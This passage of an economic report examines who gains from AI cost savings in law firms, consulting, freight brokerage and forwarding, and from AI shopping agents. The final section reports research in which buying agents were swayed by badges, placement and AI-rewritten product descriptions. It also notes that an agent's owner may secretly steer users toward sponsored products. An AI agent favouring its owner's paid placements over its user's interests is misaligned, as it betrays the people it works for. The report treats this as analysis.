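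AI explains at most part of this. Thomson Reuters' *Law firm rates in 2026* (2025) shows that firms were already raising rates two or three times as fast as inflation between 2007 and 2019. It reports that firms believe they have learned they can charge more per hour if they deliver more value per hour, and AI fits that reasoning very well. Total hours are also a poor measure of AI's effect on a single matter, because firms may have finished each matter faster and taken on more of them. Settling the question would require the cost of comparable matters before and after AI, which nobody seems to have published for the market as a whole.

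### What clients say they have saved

Surveys of in-house lawyers, who work for a company and hire law firms on its behalf, have produced very different results on whether those firms' use of AI saves clients money. Everlaw's *Generative AI’s Growing Strategic Value for Corporate Law Departments* covers 657 in-house lawyers in 30 countries in 2025. Asked what savings they had already seen from outside firms' use of AI, with several answers allowed, 59 percent chose "no noticeable savings yet." Faster work was reported by 20 percent and fewer billed hours for tasks such as drafting by 13 percent, but only 7 percent reported lower total costs than on similar past matters. Among those who had seen no savings, 63 percent thought it was too early, 58 percent said that firms had not adjusted their pricing, and 43 percent said that clients had not pushed firms very hard.

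Juro's *State of in-house 2026* (2026) found even less. Of 132 in-house lawyers in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the US, 84 percent had seen no noticeable reduction in fees or hours that they could clearly attribute to AI, and 11 percent said fees had gone up. Most worked in small legal teams, which may have little bargaining power. While 72 percent believed that law firms kept all or most of the savings, they mostly can't see the firms' accounts, and only 7 percent of respondents said their firms had been open about using AI.

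A new Everlaw survey of 300 American in-house lawyers, published in October 2026, found nearly the opposite. Only 8 percent had seen no savings from their law firms' use of AI, while 23 percent reported "slight" savings, 56 percent "moderate" and 13 percent "significant" (Pasternak 2026, *New Research*).

A year of progress probably explains some of the change. Geography explains little, because 56 percent of respondents in the Americas had reported no savings in 2025. The two surveys also had different answer options. The four shares in the 2026 survey add up to 100 percent, with no share for respondents who were unsure, whereas in 2025 most respondents didn't know whether their firms used AI.

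Respondents may also be making different comparisons. For example, a matter that took 100 hours at $600 an hour in 2023 cost $60,000. If it now takes 70 hours at $798, it costs $55,860. The client has saved 30 percent compared with 100 hours at today's rate, and 7 percent compared with the old bill. Both surveys could therefore be accurate, but neither checked any invoices. Everlaw and Juro also both sell AI software to legal departments, though that gives them no obvious reason to get such different answers.

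Companies' spending plans don't suggest a collapse in fees. In late 2025, 36 percent of general counsel (companies' chief lawyers) expected to spend more on outside firms over the next year and 20 percent expected to spend less, according to Thomson Reuters figures cited in Nguyen's *The AI Dividend*, a sponsored article by the head of a company that sells contract software. But Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) warned of cutbacks and a contraction in the market by the middle of 2026. Law firms' strong first half suggests that the market did not contract by then.

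Also in October 2026, Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* looked at the law firms' side. Among legal professionals at firms that use AI, 64 percent said it had increased revenue, up from 36 percent a year earlier. Firms using Clio's own AI took in 8.1 percent more per lawyer, or about $1,800 a month, than comparable firms without it. AI may not account for the whole difference, since successful firms may be more likely to buy it.

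Clio also expects lawyers to bill for 42 percent of an eight-hour day in 2026, up from 39 percent in 2025. The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) contrasts this rise with Everlaw's finding that clients are using AI to send firms less work. Both can be true, because a lawyer whose AI handles unbilled administration can bill more hours without charging any client more, and because Clio's data cover tens of thousands of firms, while Everlaw surveyed only corporate clients.

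### Pressure from the largest clients

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that three Wall Street banks wanted a share of law firms' savings from AI. Goldman Sachs asked firms how much time AI was saving them. Citigroup added a similar question to its bidding process, and its global head of legal, Adam Meshel, said that if AI has reduced the hours, "our expectation is for costs to come down significantly per transaction." Morgan Stanley plans to put most of its outside legal work out to competitive bidding by the end of the year and pay for it through arrangements such as fixed fees. Its general counsel, Eric Grossman, expects the bank to pay less but thinks firms could remain as profitable as before by handling more matters at lower cost, according to eDiscovery Today's *Wall Street Banks Challenge the Billable Hour Model* (2026).

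Competitive bidding could work better than asking firms about their savings. A bank that receives fixed quotes from three capable firms doesn't need to know whether the work takes 50 hours or 100. In the example, a firm with AI could bid $40,500 and earn its old profit, and a rival with the same AI might bid less. But firms can quote reliably only for work they can describe in advance. Comparison websites lowered the price of term life insurance but not whole life insurance for much the same reason. Gretta Rusanow, who advises law firms at Citigroup, expects fixed fees for routine work and hourly billing for complex work. She told the Financial Times that no formal, firm-wide shift had happened yet.

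British clients are making similar demands. At an event in London in November 2026, James Kachel of the catering company Compass Group said that its legal spending on acquisitions had not fallen far enough, despite its law firms' heavy investment in AI. Fiona Day of Lloyds Banking Group questioned how clients could keep paying £500 an hour for junior lawyers to do what AI can do for a fraction of the cost. Legal Futures' *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs* (2026) adds that both were still willing to pay a premium for specialist advice. These comments are partly negotiating positions, and it is too early to know what discounts they will produce.

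Some client demands may backfire. Thomson Reuters (2026) reports that certain clients want firms to adopt AI but refuse to pay for particular services if AI performs them. A firm that earns $600 an hour for doing a task by hand and nothing for doing it with AI has a reason to do it by hand or keep quiet about using AI. In Juro's survey, 39 percent of in-house lawyers suspected their firms of using AI without telling them.

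### Work that companies keep for themselves

Companies can also get the saving without a law firm's cooperation, by doing the work in-house. Suppose a company's own lawyer costs $150 an hour and has 60 hours to spare. The lawyer can't take on a 100-hour matter, so the company pays a firm $60,000 to handle it. With AI the matter takes 50 hours, so the company's lawyer can do it for $7,500, and the company saves $52,500 minus the cost of the AI. The possibility of moving such work in-house should also limit what firms can charge for it, even when companies keep using them.

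Michael Haynes, Juro's general counsel, gives three reasons to hire a law firm: it knows something the company doesn't, the company lacks the time, or the stakes are high enough that the company wants the protection of a second opinion. AI mainly removes the second reason. Ford's general counsel, Steven Croley, says the company is already hiring more in-house lawyers and using outside firms less where AI makes that cheaper.

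In Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), the October survey of 300 American in-house lawyers, 54 percent said that AI had already led them to send less work to law firms, and 44 percent expected it to within a year. *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that 60 percent of the 100 British firms in an HSBC survey named clients bringing work in-house as a source of disruption. It also quotes Helen Drayton, a law firm's chief executive, on clients who arrive with AI-generated strategies that the lawyer then has to spend time arguing against.

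Law firms' revenue is growing fast, which is odd if over half of corporate clients really send them less work. Artificial Lawyer's *Some Clients See Law Firm Spend Drop, Just As AI Embeds* (2025) described the same puzzle a year earlier. Higher rates explain some of the growth. A survey also counts every legal department equally, so a few very large clients with more lawsuits and mergers could add more revenue than many small ones cut. Habit also keeps work at law firms. In Axiom's *80% of In-House Teams Plan to Bring Law Firm Work Back In-House* (2026), a survey of 516 senior in-house lawyers, 61 percent of departments said they still used law firms for work because they always had. Axiom competes with law firms, so it has an interest in presenting their position as weak.

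Part of employers' saving may come from in-house lawyers working extra hours. In Juro's survey, 77 percent regularly worked beyond their contracted hours, and one general counsel complained that the time AI saves "just fills with other work."

### How law firms defend their prices

Law firms can argue that clients now get better work for the same money. Juro's survey gives this some support, as 66 percent of in-house lawyers rated the value they received from law firms as good, up from 53 percent a year earlier. But if companies now do routine work themselves and send out only difficult matters, firms will seem more valuable even if their work hasn't improved.

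The cost of AI is a weaker argument for firms keeping the savings. Law firms pay between $50 and $350 per lawyer per month for AI tools, according to an estimate in Bloomberg Law's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients*. Even $350 a month is $4,200 a year, which an associate at $798 an hour bills in less than six hours. The head of McDermott Will & Emery has suggested that a firm might spend $30 million a year on AI. Bloomberg Law's *Here Is How Big Law Is Preparing to Pay* puts that at about 1.3 percent of McDermott's 2024 revenue and more than ten times what firms told Citigroup they were spending. On a $60,000 matter, 1.3 percent is $780, compared with a saving of $19,500 if the hours fall by half. Training lawyers and checking AI's work may cost much more than the software, so firms still at that stage may have little saving to share yet.

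Liability is the most convincing argument for higher rates. A firm that advises on a $50 million acquisition is liable for its mistakes whether the work took 100 hours or 50. Hourly rates include the price of that guarantee, so halving the hours at the same rate also halves what the client pays for it. If $100 of the original $600 hourly rate covered this risk, the firm would need $200 an hour to collect the same $10,000 over 50 hours. That would justify a rate of $700, but not the $1,200 needed to keep the total fee unchanged.

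### PwC's price cuts

Consulting firms also charge largely for time, and at least one says it has shared its savings with clients. In a 2025 interview with Bloomberg News, republished by Carrier Management, PwC's chief AI officer, Dan Priest, said the firm had cut prices for some services after clients heard about its use of AI and asked for their "fair share." Priest estimated that AI had made consulting firms about 30 percent more efficient at connecting clients' computer systems, and said most of the gains had gone to clients as discounts.

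Priest also said that these price cuts had "plateaued" because AI was now improving the quality of PwC's work. That may be true, but PwC could give the same explanation if it had started keeping the savings, and Priest declined to give details of its prices. The cuts and the plateau suggest that clients who ask can get a discount but may not get another one later.

The plateau may not last. By August 2026 clients sensed they had more leverage over consultants, according to The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026). The software company SAP says new AI features will cut its customers' spending on outside consultants by up to 50 percent. Shares in the consulting firms Capgemini and Accenture had fallen by 31 and 27 percent that year, which suggests investors don't expect consultants to keep most of the gain.

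### Households and small businesses

When law firms give Goldman Sachs a discount, the bank's shareholders gain first, and the public gains only if the bank charges its own customers less. Households and small businesses can't put their legal work out to bid as the bank can. Many see only one lawyer's price, like the captive customers in the earlier pricing model, and have no in-house lawyer to do the work instead.

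Their lawyers have also changed prices less. Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue* found that 86 percent of solo lawyers and 78 percent of small firms had not changed their pricing in response to AI, compared with 46 percent of the largest firms in the survey. Yet 71 percent of clients would prefer a fixed fee. Among small and midsized firms, those that bill only by the hour outnumber those that charge only flat fees by nearly five to one, and flat fees became less common over the past year, according to data from the payments company 8am reported by Ambrogi (2026) in *Reports of the Billable Hour’s Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds*. In Britain and Ireland, by contrast, fixed or flat fees cover 53 percent of matters and hourly billing 32 percent, according to Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026* (2026), which Clio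 sponsored. Where fixed fees are already normal, lawyers keep the saving from AI until competition forces the fees down.

For many of these clients, the main gain may be legal help they previously went without. Suppose a café owner would pay up to $500 to have a lawyer check a lease. At $300 an hour, four hours of work would cost $1,200, so the owner signs without advice. If AI cuts the work to one hour, the owner pays $300 and is $200 better off. The owner still gains if the lawyer raises the rate to $450. Comparing legal bills before and after AI would miss this benefit, because the owner had no bill before.

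Others will skip the lawyer altogether. Clio found that 24 percent of American adults have used AI to answer a legal question, and that 46 percent would consult AI before contacting a lawyer. AI agents could later help these people find a cheaper lawyer when they need one.

A correct answer for almost nothing greatly helps someone who could never have paid $300 an hour, but a wrong answer can do serious harm. A tenant whose AI gives the wrong deadline for answering an eviction notice could lose the apartment, and may have no law firm to hold responsible. Corporate lawyers also worry about this within their own companies. In Everlaw's 2025 survey, 70 percent of the American respondents saw a risk that colleagues without legal training would rely on AI for legal guidance.

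## Freight brokerage: higher productivity and the gap between two prices

A freight customer can judge the service more easily than a law firm's client can, because it knows whether the truck arrived on time. But it usually can't see how much of its money reaches the trucking company. The broker keeps the difference between the price the customer pays and the price the trucking company receives (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*, 2026). American rules entitle both the customer and the trucking company to see the broker's records of a deal, but brokers' contracts commonly waive that right.

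### The gap on one load

Suppose a shipper (the company with goods to move) pays a broker $2,000 for a load, and the broker pays a trucking company $1,740. The $260 gap is the broker's gross margin. The broker spends $160 of it on running costs, including $112 for staff, and keeps $100 as profit. These proportions are close to C.H. Robinson's in 2025. If AI lets each employee handle 60 percent more loads for the same pay, the broker's staff costs fall by $42 a load, to $70.

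The broker can pass on the $42 saving by lowering the shipper's price to $1,958 or raising the trucking company's pay to $1,782. Either way, the gap narrows to $218. If the gap stays at $260, neither side has received any money from the saving, though both may have had better service. The gap in dollars per load is therefore more useful than the price of freight, which often moves by far more than $42 for reasons unrelated to brokers. But the gap doesn't show which side gained, and it can narrow because a broker is in trouble.

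### C.H. Robinson's productivity and profit

C.H. Robinson has automated much of a broker's daily work. According to its presentation *LeanAI*, the company's AI agents answer quote requests in 32 seconds, turn an emailed order into a booking in 90 seconds and set an appointment in a minute. Other agents track down missed pickups of small shipments. In January, C.H. Robinson (2026) reported that these agents had automated 95 percent of the checks for missed pickups and cut return trips by 42 percent, which also saves trucking companies fuel and drivers' time.

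C.H. Robinson says its productivity has risen more than 60 percent since the end of 2022. Not all of that gain comes from AI. The "Lean AI" program also includes ordinary efforts to remove wasted steps, and the company began large layoffs in November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, as the pandemic freight boom ended.

In the second quarter of 2026, C.H. Robinson's adjusted operating income was 19.5 percent higher than a year earlier, while its gross profit per truckload shipment was flat. Trucking prices rose steeply that year, but the gap between what shippers paid and what trucking companies received barely changed. Applied to the $2,000 load, the company's reported changes per mile would raise the shipper's price to $2,510 and the trucking company's pay to about $2,245, so the trucking company would get about $505 of the $510 increase.

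A flat gap and a higher profit suggest that C.H. Robinson cut its costs and kept the saving. The accounts for its two main divisions tell a more complicated story. (Forwarding, the second division, arranges international shipments.)

| Change from second quarter of 2025 to 2026 | North American trucking | Forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| Average headcount | −11.6% | −16.6% |
| Gross profit | +$37.1 million | +$1.2 million |
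| Running costs | +$11.3 million | −$8.4 million |
| Operating profit | +$25.9 million | +$9.6 million |

In forwarding, nearly all the extra profit came from lower running costs. In trucking, running costs rose by 4.2 percent and volume by 1.5 percent, so the cost of handling a shipment went up despite the smaller staff. Trucking's extra profit came mainly from less-than-truckload freight, in which several shippers share a truck. The company's gross profit on each of those orders, which is the gap between what the customer pays and what the trucking company receives, rose by 19.5 percent.

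Much of the saving from employing fewer people seems to have gone to those who stayed, through higher bonuses. At the 2025 average cost per employee, the 1,387 drop in headcount would have saved about $36 million for the quarter, yet total personnel spending rose by $3 million. Severance pay accounts for only about $4 million of the difference. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the rise in pay because, according to the company's release on Business Wire, a one-time benefit had lowered personnel costs in the 2025 quarter.

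Lower costs are easier to see over two years. C.H. Robinson's quarterly operating profit rose by about $77 million between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, based on its second-quarter earnings releases for 2025 and 2026. About $27 million of that came from lower running costs and $50 million from higher gross profit. The split is approximate because the sale of the company's European trucking business reduced both costs and gross profit. It still suggests that the company's owners gained more from wider gaps between shipper and carrier prices than from lower running costs, though AI may have helped with both.

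Payments to shareholders are a poor measure of the AI saving. C.H. Robinson returned $301.3 million to shareholders in the second quarter of 2026, but its net income was $186.8 million and its operations generated only $35.9 million in cash, partly because rising freight prices increased what customers owed it. Its long-term debt grew by almost $600 million in the first half of the year, so borrowing paid for much of what shareholders received.

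C.H. Robinson's net income kept growing in the third quarter, reaching $198.5 million (dpa-AFX, *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Inc. Reveals Advance In Q3 Income*, 2026), up from $163 million a year earlier (Associated Press, *C.H. Robinson*, 2025). Its gross profit per metric ton of air freight rose 28.5 percent (STAT Times, *C.H. Robinson reports air freight profit growth*, 2026).

FinancialContent's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide (NASDAQ:CHRW) reports upbeat Q3 2026* (2026) gives an operating margin of 5.1 percent of revenue, about the same as a year earlier. Revenue had grown by 29.5 percent, largely because trucks cost more, and as with real estate commissions, a steady percentage of a higher price is more money on each sale. The article nevertheless treats the steady margin as a sign of little improvement.

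### Could something other than AI explain the profits?

A weak freight market is an unlikely cause. By mid-2026, the Cass Freight Shipment Index, a measure of how much freight American companies send, had fallen year on year for 15 quarters in a row. Weak demand normally hurts brokers because more of them compete for each load. Trucks had also become scarce, which hurts brokers because they promise many shippers a fixed price for months and then hire trucks at the day's rate. If the price of a truck for the $2,000 load rises from $1,740 to $1,900, the gap on a contract load shrinks to $100, which doesn't cover the broker's running costs. To keep an average gap of $260 when half its loads are on contract, the broker has to earn $420 on each of the others.

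C.H. Robinson did something like this. Michael Castagnetto, who runs its trucking division, said the company had offset the pressure on its contract margins in the second quarter through better pricing and better information about costs (C.H. Robinson, 2026). Without AI, the average gap might have shrunk. So a flat gap doesn't prove that the company passed on none of the gains, but it suggests that some customers helped cover the cost of other customers' fixed prices.

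Hiring trucks for less probably explains part of the profit. In Transport Topics' *AI, Cost Discipline Lift C.H. Robinson in Tough Q4* (2026), Bozeman describes improving the company's "cost of hire advantage," meaning it pays less for trucks than its competitors do. Suppose AI finds a truck for $1,700 instead of $1,740. If the truck would otherwise have driven home empty, the cheaper deal puts a wasted trip to use. If the software has only detected that the driver is short of work and will accept less, the broker's extra $40 comes out of the driver's earnings. Both cases add $40 to gross profit, and neither reduces the broker's running costs.

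C.H. Robinson has also gained market share, but probably not through deep price cuts. Its North American volume grew 1.5 percent in the second quarter while the Cass index fell 3.3 percent, the thirteenth quarter in a row that it beat the index. If lower prices had driven this growth, gross profit per shipment should have fallen. The figures don't rule out that C.H. Robinson hires trucks for less than its rivals do, undercuts them and still earns the same gap, in which case shippers would be getting part of the purchasing advantage. The company doesn't disclose its actual volumes, as FreightWaves' *First look* points out, so outsiders can't calculate its gap per load in dollars and compare it with other brokers'.

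The best explanation is that C.H. Robinson has a lead over slower rivals, and customers usually gain less from such a lead than from a saving that every firm shares. The company builds its own AI agents with more than 450 engineers and data scientists, and Bozeman says its approach isn't easy to copy. In 2025 its net income rose from $465.6 million to $587.1 million even though revenue fell from $17.7 billion to $16.2 billion, so expensive freight can't be the reason. The company expects profits to keep rising and is targeting operating income of $965 million to $1.04 billion in 2026, compared with an adjusted $553 million in 2023, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s AI strategy boosts 2026 financial forecast*.

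### Looking for the saving at other brokers

If AI had lowered costs throughout the industry and competition had made brokers pass on the savings, the gap per load would shrink in dollars at most brokers while their profit per load stayed about the same. A smaller gap isn't enough to show this, because a broker whose profit per load is also shrinking is giving up earnings, not just passing on savings.

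The published figures look more like a squeeze on brokers' profits. The brokerage gross margin at RXO, another large American broker, fell from about 15 percent of revenue at the end of 2023 to about 13 percent a year later. The brokerage arm of the trucking company J.B. Hunt lost money in both 2023 and 2024. Neither company had obvious savings to pass on in those years.

Later margins will need careful reading, because a broker's percentage gross margin can fall even when it has passed no gains on to anyone. In C.H. Robinson's trucking division, gross margin fell from 14.8 to 13.1 percent of revenue in the year to the second quarter of 2026 because higher truck prices increased revenue. Gross profit per shipment held steady or rose. Someone who saw the same drop at every broker might mistake it for an industry-wide price cut.

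Most brokers also don't publish accounts. Husch Blackwell (2026) counts nearly 28,000 of them, which arrange about a third of American freight. Some may already be passing on savings, but there is no sign in the available evidence that shippers or trucking companies as a group have received much.

### Convoy and Uber Freight

Two well-funded newcomers, Convoy (founded in 2015) and Uber Freight (launched in 2017), promised to shrink the gap by letting truck drivers book loads through an app instead of over the phone. Investors valued Convoy at $3.8 billion in April 2022, but it stopped arranging freight in October 2023. Its chief executive, Dan Lewis, blamed a collapse in freight demand and a shortage of funding.

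Uber Freight survived, but in 2020 it lost $227 million, by Uber's adjusted measure, on revenue of about $1 billion, or roughly $450 on a $2,000 load. Shippers and drivers may have got good prices, but Uber's shareholders paid for them. In 2021 Uber bought Transplace, an established company that manages freight for large shippers, and by 2024 the losses had fallen to between 1 and 2 percent of revenue.

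Both companies were trying to undercut brokers whose running costs were a small share of the price. Even a broker that halved the $160 of running costs in the example could lower its price by only $80, or 4 percent, without giving up profit. The apps made booking easier, but people still had to deal with late trucks, damaged goods and changed appointments. Established brokers soon had apps too.

AI agents may do better because they can handle many of the calls and emails that the apps left to people. Convoy's technology may also help spread the saving. The logistics company Flexport bought it after Convoy closed, then sold it in 2025 to DAT, which runs an online marketplace for loads and offers the software to brokers. Small brokers can now rent a system that took hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money to build.

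### Freight forwarders

Forwarders arrange international shipments by sea and air, which involve more paperwork than a domestic truckload. In a Journal of Commerce article (Johnson 2026), Amit Maheshwari estimates that AI should cut the cost of routine file handling by 15 to 35 percent over two to three years. Maheshwari is the chief executive of Softlink, which sells software to forwarders, and the estimate applies to forwarders that already have decent data and orderly procedures. Other vendors in the article promise larger savings. Maheshwari expects smaller savings on files with many exceptions, and says forwarders will still need people who understand customs risk or can sort out a failed delivery.

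Many forwarders have already cut these costs by moving the work to cheaper countries. In Johnson's example, handling a shipment's administration costs $180 in the country of destination and $120 in the country of origin. A 35 percent saving would lower the $180 to $117, just below the $120 cost abroad, but a 15 percent saving would lower it only to $153. A forwarder that has already moved its paperwork therefore has less to gain, and on a $4,000 shipment even the larger saving, $63, is less than 2 percent of the price.

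Industry observers disagree about whether customers will get any of the savings. JP Morgan projected in February that successful use of AI could cut staff costs at the leading European forwarders by 20 percent and bring double-digit growth in operating profit by 2028. That projection assumes the forwarders keep a good part of the savings. Graham Cousins, a former strategy chief at the logistics company Vanguard, sees a risk that they won't. If one forwarder cuts its prices to reflect its lower costs, he writes, "the rest of the market will follow."

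C.H. Robinson's forwarding results are slight evidence of narrower gaps. In the second quarter of 2026, its gross profit fell by 4 percent per ocean shipment and by 7.5 percent per customs transaction, but rose by a third per ton of air freight. Ocean prices were also rising, which can reduce a forwarder's profit when it has already promised its customers a price, so competition over AI savings is only one possible cause.

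AI fees could also reduce the saving, since they tend to rise with the number of shipments. Jamie Andrade of SEKO Logistics told Johnson that she is building some tools in-house for this reason, using AI that writes code. If a mid-sized forwarder can build its own tools this way, C.H. Robinson's 450 engineers may not protect its lead for long.

### Does the Montgomery ruling favor large brokers?

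On May 14, 2026, the US Supreme Court made freight brokers easier to sue by ruling unanimously that federal law does not block claims that a broker was negligent in choosing a trucking company. Shawn Montgomery had brought such a claim against the broker C.H. Robinson after he lost a leg when a truck it hired hit his vehicle. The Court did not decide whether C.H. Robinson was negligent, and the formal judgment, US Supreme Court's *Shawn Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC, et al* (2026), sends the case back to the lower court. Two justices added that brokers who take reasonable care in vetting trucking companies should be able to limit their liability, according to Hanson Bridgett (2026).

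Vetting systems and insurance are partly fixed costs, which gives large brokers an advantage. If the ruling costs a broker an extra $300,000 a year, that is $1 a load for a firm that arranges 300,000 loads and $100 a load for one that arranges 3,000, enough to eliminate the smaller firm's entire profit in the earlier example. The insurance broker Howden reports that small and mid-sized firms are finding it harder to buy more than $5 million to $10 million of additional cover, while large shippers demand at least $25 million. C.H. Robinson has $137 million of auto liability cover and expects no material increase in its insurance costs, according to MarketBeat (2026).

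The Supreme Court ruling may also change how shippers choose brokers. In Transport Topics' *Small brokers and carriers face pressure after SCOTUS ruling*, Shannon Breen of the broker FreightVana expects mid-sized shippers to think harder about the risk behind a small broker's low price. That would reduce the price competition that could force large brokers to share their AI savings. Many of the people predicting this stand to gain from it, since large carriers and brokers have been presenting the ruling to investors as an advantage, according to Trucking Dive.

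A broker that arranges a hundred times as many loads can expect about a hundred times as many crashes, so size doesn't protect it from the accidents themselves. C.H. Robinson pays the first $10 million of each auto liability claim itself, according to an analysts' report quoted in FreightWaves' *Post-Montgomery, focus grows on fate of 3PL insurance premiums*. In August, Carrier Management (2026) described a $604 million advisory verdict against C.H. Robinson and two other defendants. The verdict doesn't bind the judge, but even a quarter of that sum would exceed the company's auto liability cover.

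The ruling probably favors large brokers over small ones, but it may not make the large ones more profitable. Trucking companies with good safety records may be the clearer winners. Analysts at TD Cowen, quoted by Trucking Dive, expect freight to shift to these companies and unsafe competitors to leave the market, which would let the remaining companies charge more. A lawyer for brokers in the same article expects brokers to raise their rates too. Shippers could then pay more even as AI makes brokers cheaper to run, but other people on the road would be safer.

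## When customers and sellers both use AI to search and set prices

Most of the savings so far have come from intermediaries using AI to cut their own costs. Customers can also use AI, and they may gain more from it than from any savings an intermediary passes on, because an AI agent that compares offers can push down margins that existed long before AI.

The investor Clifford Sosin argues that many companies make money because customers don't bother to monitor them or shop around (*Might AI hurt corporate profits?*, an email published by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in June 2026). Bank of America holds $2 trillion of deposits, and Sosin thinks its customers do nothing to earn the most on them. An AI agent could collect a dozen bids even for a taxi ride or a pair of socks. Sosin guesses that corporate profit margins might fall by one to two percentage points from about 12 percent.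 If the economy also grew by 10 percent and companies' sales grew with it, every $100 of sales would become $110. The profit on those sales would then fall from $12 to $11 if margins fell by two points, or stay about the same, at $12.10, if they fell by one.

Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to reduce profit margins most where firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use the phone. Agents can also bargain without tiring, for example by starting talks over a summer rental more than a year ahead and negotiating with many owners at once. But the five economists call the net effect on welfare an empirical question. One of them works for Amazon, which has a stake in how freely agents can shop.

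The argument has four premises: margins depend partly on customers not comparing or switching, agents make comparing and switching nearly effortless, agents act in their users' interests, and sellers can't undo the effect.

### From 30 to 80 percent

In the earlier model, two firms each have a marginal cost of $88, and customers will pay at most $112. Suppose 30 percent of customers compare both prices today, and AI agents raise that share to 80 percent.

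| | 30 percent compare | 80 percent compare |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $104.80 | $92.80 |
| Customers who compare pay | $103.56 | $92.35 |
| Customers who see one price pay | $105.33 | $94.59 |
| Average price if marginal cost falls by $6 | $103.00 | $88.00 |

Customers gain $12 on average, all of it from the firms. People without an agent also pay almost $11 less. When there is a later saving of $6, customers get $4.80 of it instead of $1.80.

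If the firms could recognize agents, they would charge $88 to customers who compare and $112 to everyone else. The average price would still be $92.80, but the fifth of customers who don't compare would pay $6.67 more than they did when few people had agents.

The fall in price may also be too large to last. At $92.80, a sale earns $4.80 over marginal cost, which doesn't cover the $7 of overheads per sale in the report's first example. Unless AI also cuts overheads, one firm might close and leave the other free to charge everybody $112.

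### Which margins depend on customers not comparing

The first premise is true of some intermediaries. Term life insurance became cheaper once websites made it easy to compare prices, and many households and small businesses still see only one lawyer's price. Freight is a weaker case. A shipper can already ask several brokers for a quote, and C.H. Robinson's operating profit is only about 5 percent of revenue. Even if agents competed away all of that profit, shippers would pay at most about 5 percent less unless other costs also fell.

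Price differences between sellers have persisted despite the Internet, which many economists expected to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that people's time became more valuable as they became more productive, so they still had reason to limit their searching. AI agents would remove that obstacle by searching for them. But easier search can also raise prices when products differ. A bakery whose agent finds an insurer that specializes in bakeries may accept a higher premium, because no other policy fits as well.

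### How well agents compare and switch

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models as buyers in a mock online shop that displayed eight products at a time. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9 percent of the time. Older models did worse. All of these models are now well behind the best, so current agents probably make this mistake less often.

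Other results had less to do with skill. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it, and telling the models to ignore position hardly reduced the effect. Choices also differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45 percent of the time, while the other two chose it about 25 percent of the time.

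Without further instructions, the models were only about as sensitive to price as human shoppers. A 1 percent price rise reduced sales of a product with a small market share by roughly 1.6 to 2.2 percent. A seller facing a constant elasticity of 2 would maximize profit by charging twice its marginal cost, so agents like these wouldn't reduce margins much. The models became far more sensitive to price when the instructions told them to put price first. How much agents lower prices may therefore depend on what users ask them to prioritize.

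Comparing sellers is also easier to automate than switching between them. An agent can move a car insurance policy at renewal by filling in forms. But a company that leaves its law firm loses people who know its history, and no agent can transfer all of that knowledge.

### Whom the agents work for

Users often can't check the third premise. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, points out that users can't see whether an agent has an incentive to promote sponsored products, and that the company behind the agent has no incentive to tell them.

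Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's own agent may work better on that platform because it can use more of the platform's data and tools, but it can also steer customers toward whatever earns the platform the most. An independent agent can look beyond the platform, but its owner also needs revenue. Sosin's biggest example of a margin at risk is Google Search, where advertisers pay to appear at the top. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could become free and supported by advertising, much as search is now.

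Ads labeled as ads may not work well on AI agents. In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, a "sponsored" label lowered a product's share of purchases from 10 percent to 8 or 9 percent. An "Overall Pick" badge, which the researchers assigned at random, raised it to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model. They calculate that the badge would let a seller charge 65 to 138 percent more without losing sales. A platform could therefore charge sellers a lot for such a badge.

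If most customers used one company's agents, that company would become a new intermediary. Suppose all purchases in the two-firm example go through its agents, although a fifth of customers still ask for a particular firm by name. If the company charges the firms $10 a sale, their marginal cost rises to $98 and the average price to $100.80. Customers lose $8 of the $12 they had gained, and the firms' margin shrinks by another $2.

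Sosin doubts that AI companies will earn much, because cheap and open models are close behind the leading ones. That would limit what an agent's owner can charge if users can easily switch agents. But an agent that holds years of a family's medical, financial and shopping records may be hard to leave, even if the model it runs on costs almost nothing.

### Can sellers resist?

Amazon has tried to block a shopping assistant built into Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. The assistant can shop on Amazon.com for its user. *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026) dates the public dispute to November 2025. In March 2026 Amazon won a court order barring the assistant from customers' accounts, but a federal appeals court threw the order out on August 4. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to win under federal and California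 hacking laws because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court left that ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The ruling makes it harder for suppliers to shut agents out, but the case has gone back to the lower court. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service. The decision also concerned a browser that runs on the shopper's own computer, so an agent that visits a website from its provider's servers might fare worse in court.

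Sellers can also let agents use their sites but make them less useful. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, lets site owners charge agents for reading their pages, so comparing a hundred offers might no longer be free. Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to make their prices more confusing, as firms did when customers began comparing prices online. A capable agent could read the extra fine print, but it can't warn the customer about a fee that the seller reveals only after the sale.

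Rewriting the product page is even easier. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description, with instructions not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying, and by more than 20 points in the best cases, but three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect. If every seller did this, the gains would partly cancel out, and customers would choose among the same products with better-written descriptions.

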